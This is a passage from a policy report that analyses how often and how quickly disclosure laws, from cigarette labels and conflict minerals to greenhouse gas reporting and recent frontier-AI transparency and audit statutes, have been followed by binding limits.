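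Tobacco companies had some reason to accept the ban. Since 1967 the FCC had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give airtime to anti-smoking messages, and that requirement ended when the commercials stopped. The 1970 law also widened federal preemption by barring states from imposing any health-based requirement or prohibition on cigarette advertising.

The ban restricted advertising but not the cigarette itself. In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, using its powers under the 1938 drug law. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2000, by five votes to four. One of the majority's reasons was that Congress had passed a series of tobacco laws since 1965, mostly on labels and advertising, and had kept cigarettes on the market. In the majority's view, these laws formed a separate scheme that excluded regulation by the FDA. The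 ruling is unusually direct evidence that a disclosure regime can hold back limits, because the judges cited the earlier laws as a reason to block the FDA.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in June 2009, 44 years after the label law. A ban on cigarettes with fruit, clove and most other flavours took effect that September, though it did not cover menthol. The agency can set standards for what cigarettes contain, but it cannot ban them altogether or require companies to remove all the nicotine.

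Binding regulation thus took five and a half years for cigarette advertising and 44 years for cigarettes themselves. Neither figure measures how long Congress needed to learn from the warnings, because warnings inform smokers rather than legislators.

### Conflict minerals

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of July 2010, includes a section on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing themselves from mines that produced these metals. A company that files reports with the SEC and needs any of the four for its products must try to find out whether they came from Congo or a neighbouring country, and report the steps it took. The law does not stop the company from buying the metals, even if it reports that they came from a mine run by a militia.

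The SEC adopted detailed rules in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. That April a federal appeals court held that forcing a company to describe its own products as not found to be "conflict free" violated the constitutional protection of free speech. The court struck down that part of the rules but left most of the reporting duty in place. Pozen's 2018 law review article *Transparency's Ideological Drift* cites the case as one of several in which industry groups attacked disclosure rules as burdensome or misleading.

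Enforcement weakened in April 2017, when SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the most demanding part of the report, which covered their checks of suppliers and the outside audit of those checks. Companies could then, with little risk, file only a short account of their inquiry into the minerals' origin.

Pozen also reviews criticism of laws that require companies to report on human rights abuses in their supply chains. He cites an experiment by Adam Chilton and Galit Sarfaty suggesting that consumers could not distinguish disclosures that complied with such a law from those that did not. Another critic he cites argues that these laws can make matters worse, because companies can comply at almost no cost and get good publicity for it.

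These problems are less serious for restaurant grades, which are easy to read and warn diners about a risk to themselves. Someone buying a phone has to interpret a long corporate filing, and the people harmed by the mining live in Congo. Disclosure that relies on buyers' choices is likely to be weakest in cases like this, where the buyer bears none of the harm.

The EU instead requires due diligence. Under a regulation adopted in 2017 and applied from January 2021, companies that import more than certain volumes of the same four metals or their ores must check their suppliers for links to armed groups and serious abuses, have a plan for dealing with any they find, and generally have an outside auditor examine their work. These duties cover conflict areas anywhere in the world.

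This is an enforceable rule on conduct, so it counts as a binding limit, but it is a weak one because it does not automatically ban any shipment. Enforcement depends on national authorities. The regulation is also narrower than the American law in one respect, since it covers companies that import tin but not those that import laptops containing tin. There is no interval between disclosure and binding regulation to measure here, because the EU did not first spend several years requiring importers only to report.

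After 16 years, the US duty to disclose the use of conflict minerals has not led to binding regulation, though it still could, so it is a censored case. The EU adopted a stricter kind of rule within seven years of Dodd-Frank, without first having a reporting regime of its own, which suggests that lack of time was not the obstacle in the US.

### The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

Congress used a fiscal 2008 spending law to order EPA to write a greenhouse gas reporting rule. The resulting rule, EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), "does not require control of greenhouse gases". It applied to suppliers of fossil fuels and industrial gases and to large emitters, generally those releasing more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. According to National Law Review (2009), these sources accounted for about 85 percent of American emissions. They had to keep records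 from January 2010 and file their first reports in 2011.

In a document supporting the rule, EPA explained that it did not yet know which climate policies the government would adopt, so the data had to be good enough to support a range of them.

EPA's later limits on greenhouse gas emissions rested on different legal authority from the reporting rule. EPA issued that rule under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which lets it collect information (EPA 2025). It limited emissions from power plants under section 111 and from new vehicles under section 202. The vehicle limits also depended on EPA's December 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. EPA adopted the first vehicle limits in 2010, before any company had filed a report, so the claim that the reports prompted those limits fails the hoop test.

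In August 2015, almost six years after the reporting rule, EPA adopted carbon limits for new and existing power plants. The Supreme Court suspended the rule for existing plants in February 2016, and EPA repealed it in 2019. The limits for new plants stayed in force. The reports were probably not essential to either set of limits, because the Department of Energy had been collecting data on power plants' emissions for years.

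EPA tried again in 2024. National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026) describes the main requirements for existing coal plants. Plants that would stay open longest had to cut emissions as much as they would by capturing 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, by January 2032. Plants due to close sooner had to cut emissions as much as they would by burning 40 percent natural gas, by January 2030. EPA repealed both requirements on 14 September 2026, concluding that companies had not adequately demonstrated carbon capture at that level, that the cost was unreasonable and that plants could not meet the deadline.

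The 2024 limits never applied to an operating coal plant because both deadlines were still years away. For existing plants, the effective interval is still open after 17 years, even though EPA has adopted limits more than once. An enactment interval of six years would be very misleading here.

EPA (2026) proposes to repeal every greenhouse gas standard for power plants that the September decision left in place, including those for new gas turbines. The agency argues that section 111 gives it no authority to set any. In February 2026 it had withdrawn its 2009 finding on the danger of greenhouse gases and all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, according to National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026). Opponents have challenged the withdrawal in court.

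The reporting program is still law in late 2026, but in September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of its 47 source categories and to suspend it for the other, oil and gas, until 2034. EPA has not made the proposal final, but it has twice postponed the reports for 2025, which were due in March 2026. It first moved the deadline to 30 October, then on 8 October moved it to 10 March 2027 (EPA 2026). The reports for 2026 are due three weeks later.

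National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) gives EPA's two reasons for the second delay: it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments on the proposal, and its electronic filing system was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the delay on 22 October. Some companies have asked EPA to keep all or part of the program. A Republican and a Democratic senator have urged EPA to withdraw the proposal, saying it could harm energy exports and investment in carbon capture.

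One of EPA's arguments for ending the program is that it "is not directly related to a potential regulation", according to *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. This argument becomes easier to make as EPA repeals the limits the data might relate to. A reporting regime can therefore be less secure without limits than with them. California, for example, updated its reporting rules in September 2026 to support its own emissions cap, which can't work without reporting.

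Reporting seems to have reduced some emissions directly. Researchers writing for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, compared power plants above the 25,000-ton threshold with smaller plants that did not have to report. After 2010, the reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour by 7 percent relative to the others. The cut was 14 percent at plants owned by S&P 500 companies, possibly because of pressure from investors.

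However, companies that owned both kinds of plant increased the emission rates of their small, non-reporting plants by 25 to 60 percent. Total emissions may still have fallen, because the same percentage change involves fewer emissions at a small plant than at a large one. But the increase suggests that some of the apparent improvement came from moving emissions to plants that did not have to report them. It also means the comparison group was getting dirtier, which could make the 7 percent figure too high.

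### Pozen's argument and the reply

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that disclosure in the United States began as a companion to stricter regulation and later became an alternative to it.

In Pozen's account, reformers in the early twentieth century and in the 1960s and 1970s used disclosure but were ready to go further when it failed to protect people. Louis Brandeis, who popularised the idea of sunlight as a disinfectant for business abuses, also wanted to ban large banks from sharing directors. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, fought for years to make airbags compulsory. Since the 1980s, officials have more often chosen disclosure because it interferes less with markets. Pozen concludes that disclosure for consumers has become "a stock substitute for more robust and direct regulation".

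Regulators can deliberately substitute disclosure for binding limits. In 2017 the head of the FCC proposed to drop existing rules on how internet providers treat traffic and to require only that providers disclose their practices.

Courts can also use disclosure as a reason to remove binding limits. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for political donations and limits on their size, but struck down limits on independent campaign spending. Opponents of the remaining limits then asked why a legislature needed them if disclosure worked. Pozen argues that over the following decades conservative judges relied on the availability of disclosure to justify removing more limits, although there was little evidence that it reduced corruption. The reasoning in the 2000 tobacco ruling was similar, but it was based on what Congress had intended rather than on free speech.

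Third, disclosure may protect the company that makes it. Pozen cites a 2000 report by two federal departments on abusive home loans. The report found that written disclosures did little for low-income borrowers, most of whom could not understand the terms, and could shield lenders even where fraud might have occurred.

Pozen acknowledges that he is simplifying a complicated history and that disclosure has a mixed record, with the Toxics Release Inventory among its better examples. A larger difficulty is that the absence of limits under a disclosure regime doesn't show that disclosure prevented them unless there is evidence that limits would otherwise have passed.

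The reply to Pozen is that disclosure was often all that could pass, in which case it did not displace anything. Some of the writers he cites support this view. The historian Michael Schudson records that advocates in the 1960s and 1970s presented disclosure as the least objectionable form of regulation, and the legal scholar Paula Dalley notes that it appeals even to people who usually oppose regulation.

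This reply is convincing for greenhouse gases. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap national emissions, but it never came to a vote in the Senate. The reporting requirement had already become law as a small part of a spending bill. There is no sign that senators opposed the cap because companies were about to start reporting.

A stronger coal mining law in 1910 might not have survived in court, because as late as 1936 the Supreme Court treated coal mining as a local activity outside Congress's power over interstate commerce. The court took a broader view of that power from 1937, and Congress let federal inspectors into the mines in 1941. But constitutional doubt can't explain why fines for safety violations took until 1969. A research bureau may have been the most that Congress would pass in 1910 partly because mine owners had offered it as an alternative to inspection.

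The FTC had already adopted a stronger warning rule for cigarettes when Congress intervened to weaken it, so the 1965 label was not the most that the government could have required.

The 1965 act also barred the FTC and the states from going further. Congress could have required the same label without those clauses, and some current proposals for federal AI law raise the same choice. EPA's greenhouse gas rule had no such clause, and California and Washington went on to cap emissions while federal limits came and went. States' freedom to act is not entirely secure, since fuel manufacturers are arguing in court that the Clean Air Act preempts even New York's reporting program. The parties have paused that case until April 2027.

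## How often escalation happened, how long it took and what changed the pace

Binding limits eventually followed 16 of the 18 disclosure regimes compared here, and half of those limits came within about five and a half years. The share is probably much lower among disclosure regimes in general. Limits followed only 3 of 15 American policies that other researchers had chosen for a different purpose.

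### Eighteen regimes side by side

Each regime in the table counts as one case, measured from the adoption of its reporting duty to the first binding limit on the same activity or product, even if that limit covers only part of it. Cigarettes have an enactment interval of under five years because Congress banned broadcast advertising in 1970, although the FDA had no authority over cigarettes themselves until 2009. The sale of company shares counts as censored because neither the bribery ban of 1977 nor the audit rules of 2002 restricted which shares a company may sell. Drinking-water testing counts as a single case even though it covers multiple chemicals. Drug adverse-event reporting is missing because Congress adopted it together with premarket approval, which leaves no interval to measure.

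In the last column, "strongest" means the data prompted the limit, "middle" means they shaped a limit that was coming anyway, and "weakest" means nobody has shown that they had any influence.

| Regime | Duty adopted | First data | Limit adopted | Limit enforceable | Enactment interval (years) | Effective interval (years) | Causal grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labels (US) | 1906 | On labels | 1938 | 1938 | 32 | 32 | Weakest |
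| Coal mines (US) | 1910 | 1910s | 1952 | 1952 | 42 | 42 | Weakest |
| Utility holding companies (US) | 1928 | By 1935 | 1935 | By 1940 | 7 | 7 to 12 | Middle |
| Company shares (US) | 1933 | 1930s | None | None | Over 93 | Over 93 | None |
| Investment companies (US) | 1935 | By 1940 | 1940 | 1940 | 5 | 5 | Strongest |
| Metal and other non-coal mines (US) | 1961 | Undated | 1966 | 1966 or later | 5 | 5 or more | Weakest |
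| Cigarettes (US) | 1965 | On packs | 1970 | 1971 | 4.7 | 5.4 | Weakest |
| Mortgage lending (US) | 1975 | 1976–77 | 1977 | By 1989 | 2 | 2 to 14 | Weakest |
| Cross-border air pollution (treaty) | 1979 | Undated | 1985 | 1993 | 5.7 | 14 | Weakest |
| Ozone layer (treaty) | 1985 | 1988 or later | 1987 | 1989 | 2.5 | 4 | Weakest |
| Toxic releases (US) | 1986 | 1989 | 1990 | 1993 | 4.1 | 6.9 | Middle |
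| Climate (treaty) | 1992 | 1994 | 1997 | 2008 | 5.6 | 16 | Weakest |
| Dietary supplements (US) | 1994 | On labels | 2004 | 2004 | 10 | 10 | Weakest |
| Drinking water (US) | 1996 | 2001–05 | 2024 | Due 2029 | 28 | 33 if on time | Middle |
| Greenhouse gases (US) | 2009 | 2011 | 2015 | 2015, new power plants only | 5.8 | 6, new power plants only | Weakest |
| Conflict minerals (US) | 2010 | 2014 | None | None | Over 16 | Over 16 | None |
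| Ships (EU) | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 8 | 8.7 | Middle |
| Ships (IMO) | 2016 | Data for 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 4.7 | 6.2 | Weakest |

Dietary supplements get the weakest grade even though reports of harm led to the ephedra ban, because those reports were voluntary and the legal duty to disclose covered only ingredients. The air-pollution treaty gets the same grade for lack of evidence, though no one has ruled out an influence.

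The rule on dry cleaners gives a firmer date for when the toxic-release limits became enforceable than the estimate from coke ovens. The EPA announced it in September 1993 as the first air toxics rule under the 1990 law (EPA, 1993). Its published text gives an effective date of 22 September (EPA, 1993), six years and eleven months after Congress adopted the reporting duty. The chemical industry, whose leak at Bhopal had led to the inventory, had longer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Rules Expected to Cut 90% of Toxics in Air* (1994), rules announced in March 1994 gave chemical plants three years to modernise, which meant until about 1997, more than ten years after the reporting law.

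### Rates and medians

The 16 completed enactment intervals are 2, 2.5, 4.1, 4.7, 4.7, 5, 5, 5.6, 5.7, 5.8, 7, 8, 10, 28, 32 and 42 years. The median is just under 5.7 years. The long intervals for drinking water, drug labels and coal mines raise the mean to almost 11 years.

Adding the two censored cases barely changes the median, which for all 18 cases lies between 5.7 and 5.8 years. Both have already gone more than ten years without a limit, so they belong at the long end of the list whatever happens next. For the same reason, the shares below need no adjustment for censoring.

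| Time since the reporting duty | Limit adopted, escalated cases only | Limit adopted, all cases | Limit enforceable, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 of 16 (13%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 0 or 1 of 18 |
| 5 years | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 18 (39%) | 2 to 4 of 18 (11–22%) |
| 10 years | 13 of 16 (81%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 8 to 11 of 18 (44–61%) |

The last column has ranges because the dates for utilities, mortgages and non-coal mines are uncertain. Even so, the gap between adopting a limit and being able to enforce it is large. Lawmakers adopted a limit within five years in seven cases, but officials could enforce one that soon in at most four. The median effective interval for all 18 regimes is between eight and 13 years.

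The results depend more on what counts as a limit than on how one treats the censored cases. Three of the quick limits barely restricted the activity that companies were reporting on: the cigarette law restricted advertising, the mortgage law worked mainly through bank mergers, and the IMO's standard covered a ship's design instead of its emissions. A stricter count would date the cigarette limit to 2009 and treat mortgages and IMO shipping as censored. The share with a limit within five years would fall from 7 of 18 to 4 of 18, and the share within ten years from 13 to 10. The median would rise to nine years. Dating the drinking-water duty from EPA's first testing rule in 1999 instead of the 1996 law would shorten the drinking-water interval by three years but change none of the shares.

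These 18 cases were hand-picked, and most are well known because a limit followed or because people fought over one for decades. Thirteen are American, and they are not all independent, since four concern greenhouse gases and the same climate politics affected those four. Adding five little-known regimes without limits would cut the share followed by a limit within ten years from 72 percent to 57 percent (13 of 23). The percentages describe this list of cases and are not estimates of the chance that a new disclosure law will lead to a limit.

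### A sample chosen for another purpose

A fairer test needs regimes chosen without regard to whether limits followed. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung and colleagues studied eighteen transparency policies, fifteen of them American, to find out what makes disclosure effective. They looked for mature policies from a range of fields, with potentially important consequences and rigorous studies of their effects, and they acknowledge that the sample is not random.

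*Full Disclosure* does not classify the policies by whether a limit followed. The tally below is this reference's own, based on the histories in *Eighteen Major Cases*, which stop in 2006.

| What happened | Policies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A limit came after disclosure | Mortgage lending, toxic releases, vehicle rollovers | 3 |
| A limit came before disclosure or in the same law | Union finances, campaign contributions, workplace chemicals, drinking-water reports, restaurant hygiene | 5 |
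| No limit on record by 2006 | Company finances, plant closings, nutrition labels, hospital performance, school performance, sex offenders' addresses, terrorism alerts | 7 |

By this count, 3 of 15 policies escalated, or 20 percent. Five of the other twelve could not have escalated under the definition used here, because a limit already existed or was set by the same law. For example, Los Angeles inspectors could already close a dirty restaurant before the county made restaurants post grades. Without those five, the share is 3 of 10, or 30 percent. Terrorism alerts may not belong in the count either, since the government was warning the public about attackers and had no company to regulate. Leaving them out as well gives 3 of 9, or 33 percent.

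The three limits came after two, four and about five years. The other six policies in the group of nine had each run for at least twelve years by 2006, so the ten-year share is also 33 percent. That is less than half the 72 percent in the first sample. The figure is fragile, because reclassifying one policy would change it by 11 percentage points.

Several of the classifications are debatable. The 1959 law on union finances is listed among the laws that combined disclosure with limits because it also set standards for democratic governance, but those standards did not restrict how unions spent money. Campaign contributions became subject to disclosure and limits together in 1971, but a federal disclosure law had existed since 1910. Counting from 1910 would make this a case of escalation after as long as 61 years. School report cards nearly counted as escalation. In 2001, seven years after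 requiring states to publish results, Congress tied federal aid to schools' reported improvement, but states can still refuse the money.

The two samples also share mortgages, toxic releases and company finances, so vehicle rollovers are the only new example of a limit in the second. The second sample also leans toward policies that were less likely to lead to limits. Fung and colleagues looked at policies meant to work through the choices of buyers, workers and residents, and observe that legislators often pick disclosure when a uniform rule would be hard to write. Nutrition labels fit that description, since Congress would not have banned saturated fat. Workplace chemicals also fit, because regulators had set exposure limits for benzene, lead and some other very toxic substances, but writing separate limits for hundreds of thousands of products seemed impractical. Reports that go to a regulator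 might lead to limits more often than this sample suggests.

Neither sample comes close to covering the whole population. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, the second chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes a search of federal regulations issued from 1996 to 2005. Under a strict definition, 133 final rules relied on this kind of disclosure. That is about 13 a year, not counting the states or other countries.

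Many of the 133 rules, such as a 1997 rule that changed the serving sizes on food labels, amended older regimes. If only one in five created a new regime, that would still make about 27 in a decade, more than the 18 cases in the first sample, which span over a century. If none of the 27 led to a limit within ten years, adding them would cut the first sample's ten-year share to 13 of 45, or 29 percent. If a third of them did, as in *Full Disclosure*, the share would be 22 of 45, or 49 percent.

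The mix of subjects also differs. Eight of the 18 regimes in the first sample concerned the environment, and all eight led to limits. About 7 percent of the 133 federal rules concerned the environment, while nearly half concerned finance or consumer products, where lawmakers more often leave the decision to the buyer.

### Five things that might speed escalation

Focusing events did not always produce limits, although they have the best reputation for doing so. The 1938 drug law fits that reputation, because an earlier bill had stalled until Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people. But in 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and its report led to neither a limit nor compulsory public disclosure. Within weeks, 51 percent of the public had heard of the report, and President Clinton had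 backed its goal of halving errors in five years. *Eighteen Major Cases* recounts how hospitals and doctors then resisted publishing errors hospital by hospital. In 2005 Congress settled for a voluntary reporting system with strong confidentiality.

Existing legal authority lets an agency act when a legislature will not. EPA adopted carbon limits for power plants in 2015 under the Clean Air Act, although a bill to cap national emissions had never come to a vote in the Senate. But EPA had authority over toxic air pollutants from 1970 and, as *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* notes, regulated only a few in the next twenty years. Limits adopted under existing authority are also easier to remove. EPA repealed its carbon rules for existing coal plants in 2026 without a new law.

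A deadline helps if somebody can enforce it, as an environmental group did for perchlorate. But the EU added ships to its carbon market without an enforceable deadline, and took 20 years less to do so than the American drinking-water programme took to produce its first limit. Agencies can also miss precise deadlines. President Bush signed the Clean Air Act amendments on 15 November 1990, according to the EPA. The agency had two years to issue the first forty standards, and had issued none when the deadline passed. The dry-cleaning rule came ten months after the deadline.

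Lawmakers do not always need an agreed measure of harm before they can set a limit. Congress ordered limits on toxic releases with only figures in pounds to go on, and it based them on technology instead of health. Regulators did have such a measure for rollovers. A five-star vehicle had at most a 10 percent chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, while a one-star vehicle had at least a 40 percent chance. Congress also told regulators to develop a road test, so by 2005 they could measure performance against a minimum standard. An agreed measure is therefore most useful when the limit depends on how much harm is acceptable.

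The cost of a remedy affects whether officials act and which industry they regulate first. EPA estimated that a typical dry cleaner would pay $6,300 for equipment and $1,000 a year to run it. It expected customers to pay less than one percent more and emissions from uncontrolled machines to fall by up to 80 percent. The agency exempted the smallest shops from installing the main equipment. The low cost probably helps explain why this was the first standard under the 1990 law, although EPA did not explain the order in which it wrote the rules. Coal mining is a counterexample, because crushed rock was known to prevent many explosions decades before Congress gave officials any power to enforce safety rules.

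Cost seems the most useful of the five factors if it includes what the regulated companies stand to gain. In at least four of the seven regimes that were followed by a limit within five years, companies had a reason to accept it. Chemical manufacturers expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. Broadcast stations no longer had to air anti-smoking messages once cigarette commercials stopped. Investment companies had helped redraft the bill that would regulate them, and many shipowners could meet the IMO's efficiency standard by limiting engine power. Mine owners had no comparable incentive.

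A limit may also come quickly because it demands little. The cigarette companies kept selling the same cigarettes after 1970, and shipping emissions kept growing after the IMO's standard took effect. These intervals are therefore not a reliable estimate of how long a strict limit takes.

These cases don't provide a clean test of any of the five factors. Several factors usually changed together, as they did for ozone, and anyone who rates a remedy as "affordable" decades later already knows whether lawmakers adopted it. Sixteen limits are also too few to separate the effects of five factors statistically.

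### What the data did and what disasters did

The disclosed data prompted one of the 16 limits, the one on investment companies, and shaped four others. For the remaining eleven, nobody has shown that the data had any influence. Disasters also explain fewer of the limits than their reputation suggests. At least seven limits came without a fresh disaster or scandal: those on investment companies, cigarettes, mortgage lending, national greenhouse gas emissions, American power plants, and ships under both the EU and the IMO. The timing of several of these depended on a treaty review, an expiring clause in a statute or a government's wider legislative programme.

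Disasters had the most influence on when lawmakers acted. Deaths from the elixir and the mine explosions explain much better than any report why Congress passed laws in 1938 and 1952. They explain less well what a law contains, because an explosion can lead legislators to regulate coal mines without showing which mines need the strictest rules.

Disasters also produce disclosure duties, sometimes very quickly. Los Angeles County adopted its restaurant grades one month after a television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. In 1993 a microbe in Milwaukee's drinking water made about 400,000 people sick, and three years later Congress responded by requiring annual reports to customers. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* finds that most policies of this kind began as responses to a perceived crisis, and that officials have often used disclosure as a tentative first step. Its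 own table contradicts one of its examples of such a first step. The text places a rule on reporting customers' complaints to carmakers several years before the Firestone tyre scandal of 2000, but the table lists the rule under 2002. The Los Angeles and Milwaukee cases are better evidence that crises lead to disclosure rules. They also suggest that a legislature that responds to a disaster with a reporting duty may not return to the subject until something else forces it to.

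The data affected the content of the regulations. In the four middle-grade cases, as in the study of investment companies, officials had the information in a form they could use to write law. For example, the EU used ships' reports to calculate how many allowances to issue.

Disclosure aimed at buyers has a much weaker record in the first sample. Drug labels, cigarette warnings and supplement labels all have the weakest grade, and share prospectuses and conflict-minerals reports have not led to any limits on the activities they describe. Labels can change what shoppers buy without giving legislators new information.

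Vehicle rollovers are an exception, because buyers' reactions changed the products and then the politics. According to Fung and colleagues, the number of models with only one or two stars fell from thirty in 2001 to one in 2005. Over roughly the same period, the share of new vehicles with electronic stability control rose from under 5 percent to 20 percent. The car industry had blocked a rollover standard for two decades before its resistance weakened. There is a reasonable case for giving the ratings the strongest grade, but it is not secure, because national publicity about fatal accidents in 2000 came only a year before the first ratings, and either the publicity or the ratings could have pushed manufacturers to redesign their cars.

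## How fast AI disclosure rules have become stricter since 2023

American AI law moved from disclosure to verification in just over nine months, between California's transparency law of September 2025 and an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires annual audits. The audits do not start until 2028. No American statute yet sets a safety standard that the most capable AI models must meet, apart from the standards their developers write for themselves. The European Union put disclosure and a duty to reduce risk into the same law in 2024.

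### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make companies report to the federal government on their largest AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to tell officials, but not the public, about their training plans, how they protected finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order was a disclosure regime because it did not stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly in those tests.

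President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalized it. A reporting duty is much harder to end when a final rule requires it, as the EPA has found with greenhouse gas reporting.

### California's vetoed limit and the law that replaced it

California's legislature tried to set limits before it required disclosure. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from starting to train a large model until they had a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

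Technology companies fought SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, Newsom said the bill overreached, but he agreed that some guardrails were needed and commissioned an expert report. The report recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protection. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53 along those lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

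If California later adopts a limit, the claim that SB 53's reports prompted it will have difficulty passing the hoop test, because the campaign for limits began before the reports. Campaigns for limits also predated the reports under the climate convention and the Toxics Release Inventory. SB 53's reports could still shape what a limit covers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously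 injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Most of this was already common practice. According to the law's findings, the major developers had voluntarily published such frameworks, though not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. That helps explain why SB 53 passed where SB 1047 had failed. Anthropic supported SB 53 early, and OpenAI and Meta gave it mild support. Legislators also softened the bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and keeping the assessments of internal risks confidential.

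### Breaking one's own safety framework

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one respect, by requiring large developers to implement and comply with the frameworks they publish. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen until outside testers have approved the safeguards. If it releases such a model without that approval, it breaks the law, even if it publishes an accurate account of what it did. A pure disclosure law would require only the accurate account.

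But the company chose that rule itself, because SB 53 lists topics for the framework to cover without setting how safe a model must be. The company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could drop the requirement for outside approval, explain that competitors had released similar models, and go ahead. The penalty is also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the minimum annual revenue at which the framework requirement applies.

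Read literally, the definition used for the historical cases makes the duty to comply an enforceable rule on conduct. If that duty counted as a binding limit, California would have adopted disclosure and a limit together, leaving no interval to measure. It is better classified as disclosure with an enforceable promise attached, because the state sets no minimum standard for the promise. Oregon's 1989 law on toxic chemicals, which let factories set their own goals for reducing pollution, did not count as a limit for much the same reason. On this reading, California is a censored case that had gone about 14 months without a binding limit by early December 2026.

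Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but nobody is required to decide whether disclosure is enough.

### New York and the first audit law

New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, groups the amended act with SB 53 as laws that mainly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

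Illinois added a verification requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must describe any failure to comply and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. Failing to get an audit is a violation, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

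Auditors check whether the company complies with the act, which mainly requires the company to follow its own framework. They do not test whether a model is safe enough to release.

Two intervals follow from these dates:

| Starting point | To the first audit statute (6 July 2026) | To the first audit duty (1 January 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting order, 30 October 2023 | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months |
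| SB 53, 29 September 2025 | 280 days | 2 years 3 months |

The 280 days run from California's law to Illinois's, so they don't measure how long either state took to move from disclosure to verification. Illinois had no earlier law of this kind and adopted both together, while California has still not made audits compulsory. There is also no sign that the information companies disclosed under SB 53 led Illinois to act. Compulsory audits had been proposed at least as early as SB 1047. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, although legislators can rewrite a bill completely before passing it.

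SB 53's wording influenced the Illinois act, which uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same measure of catastrophic risk. One state's disclosure law can therefore speed up another's by providing a text to copy, regardless of what the disclosure reports contain.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed California's next two laws, which prepare for AI audits but don't require them. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising expert "independent verification organizations". Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit. A developer might still want one, because if somebody sued over harm from its model, a court could treat an audit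 that met the state's standards as relevant evidence.

An earlier version of SB 813 was stronger. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created a state commission to set minimum standards for assessing AI systems, along with more demanding safety standards. The law has no commission. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards compulsory audits and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She may well be right, but a registry of auditors does not commit the state to requiring audits.

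### The European Union did both at once

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, between Biden's order and Newsom's veto. The act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents, protect them from theft, and "assess and mitigate" large-scale risks to the public. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

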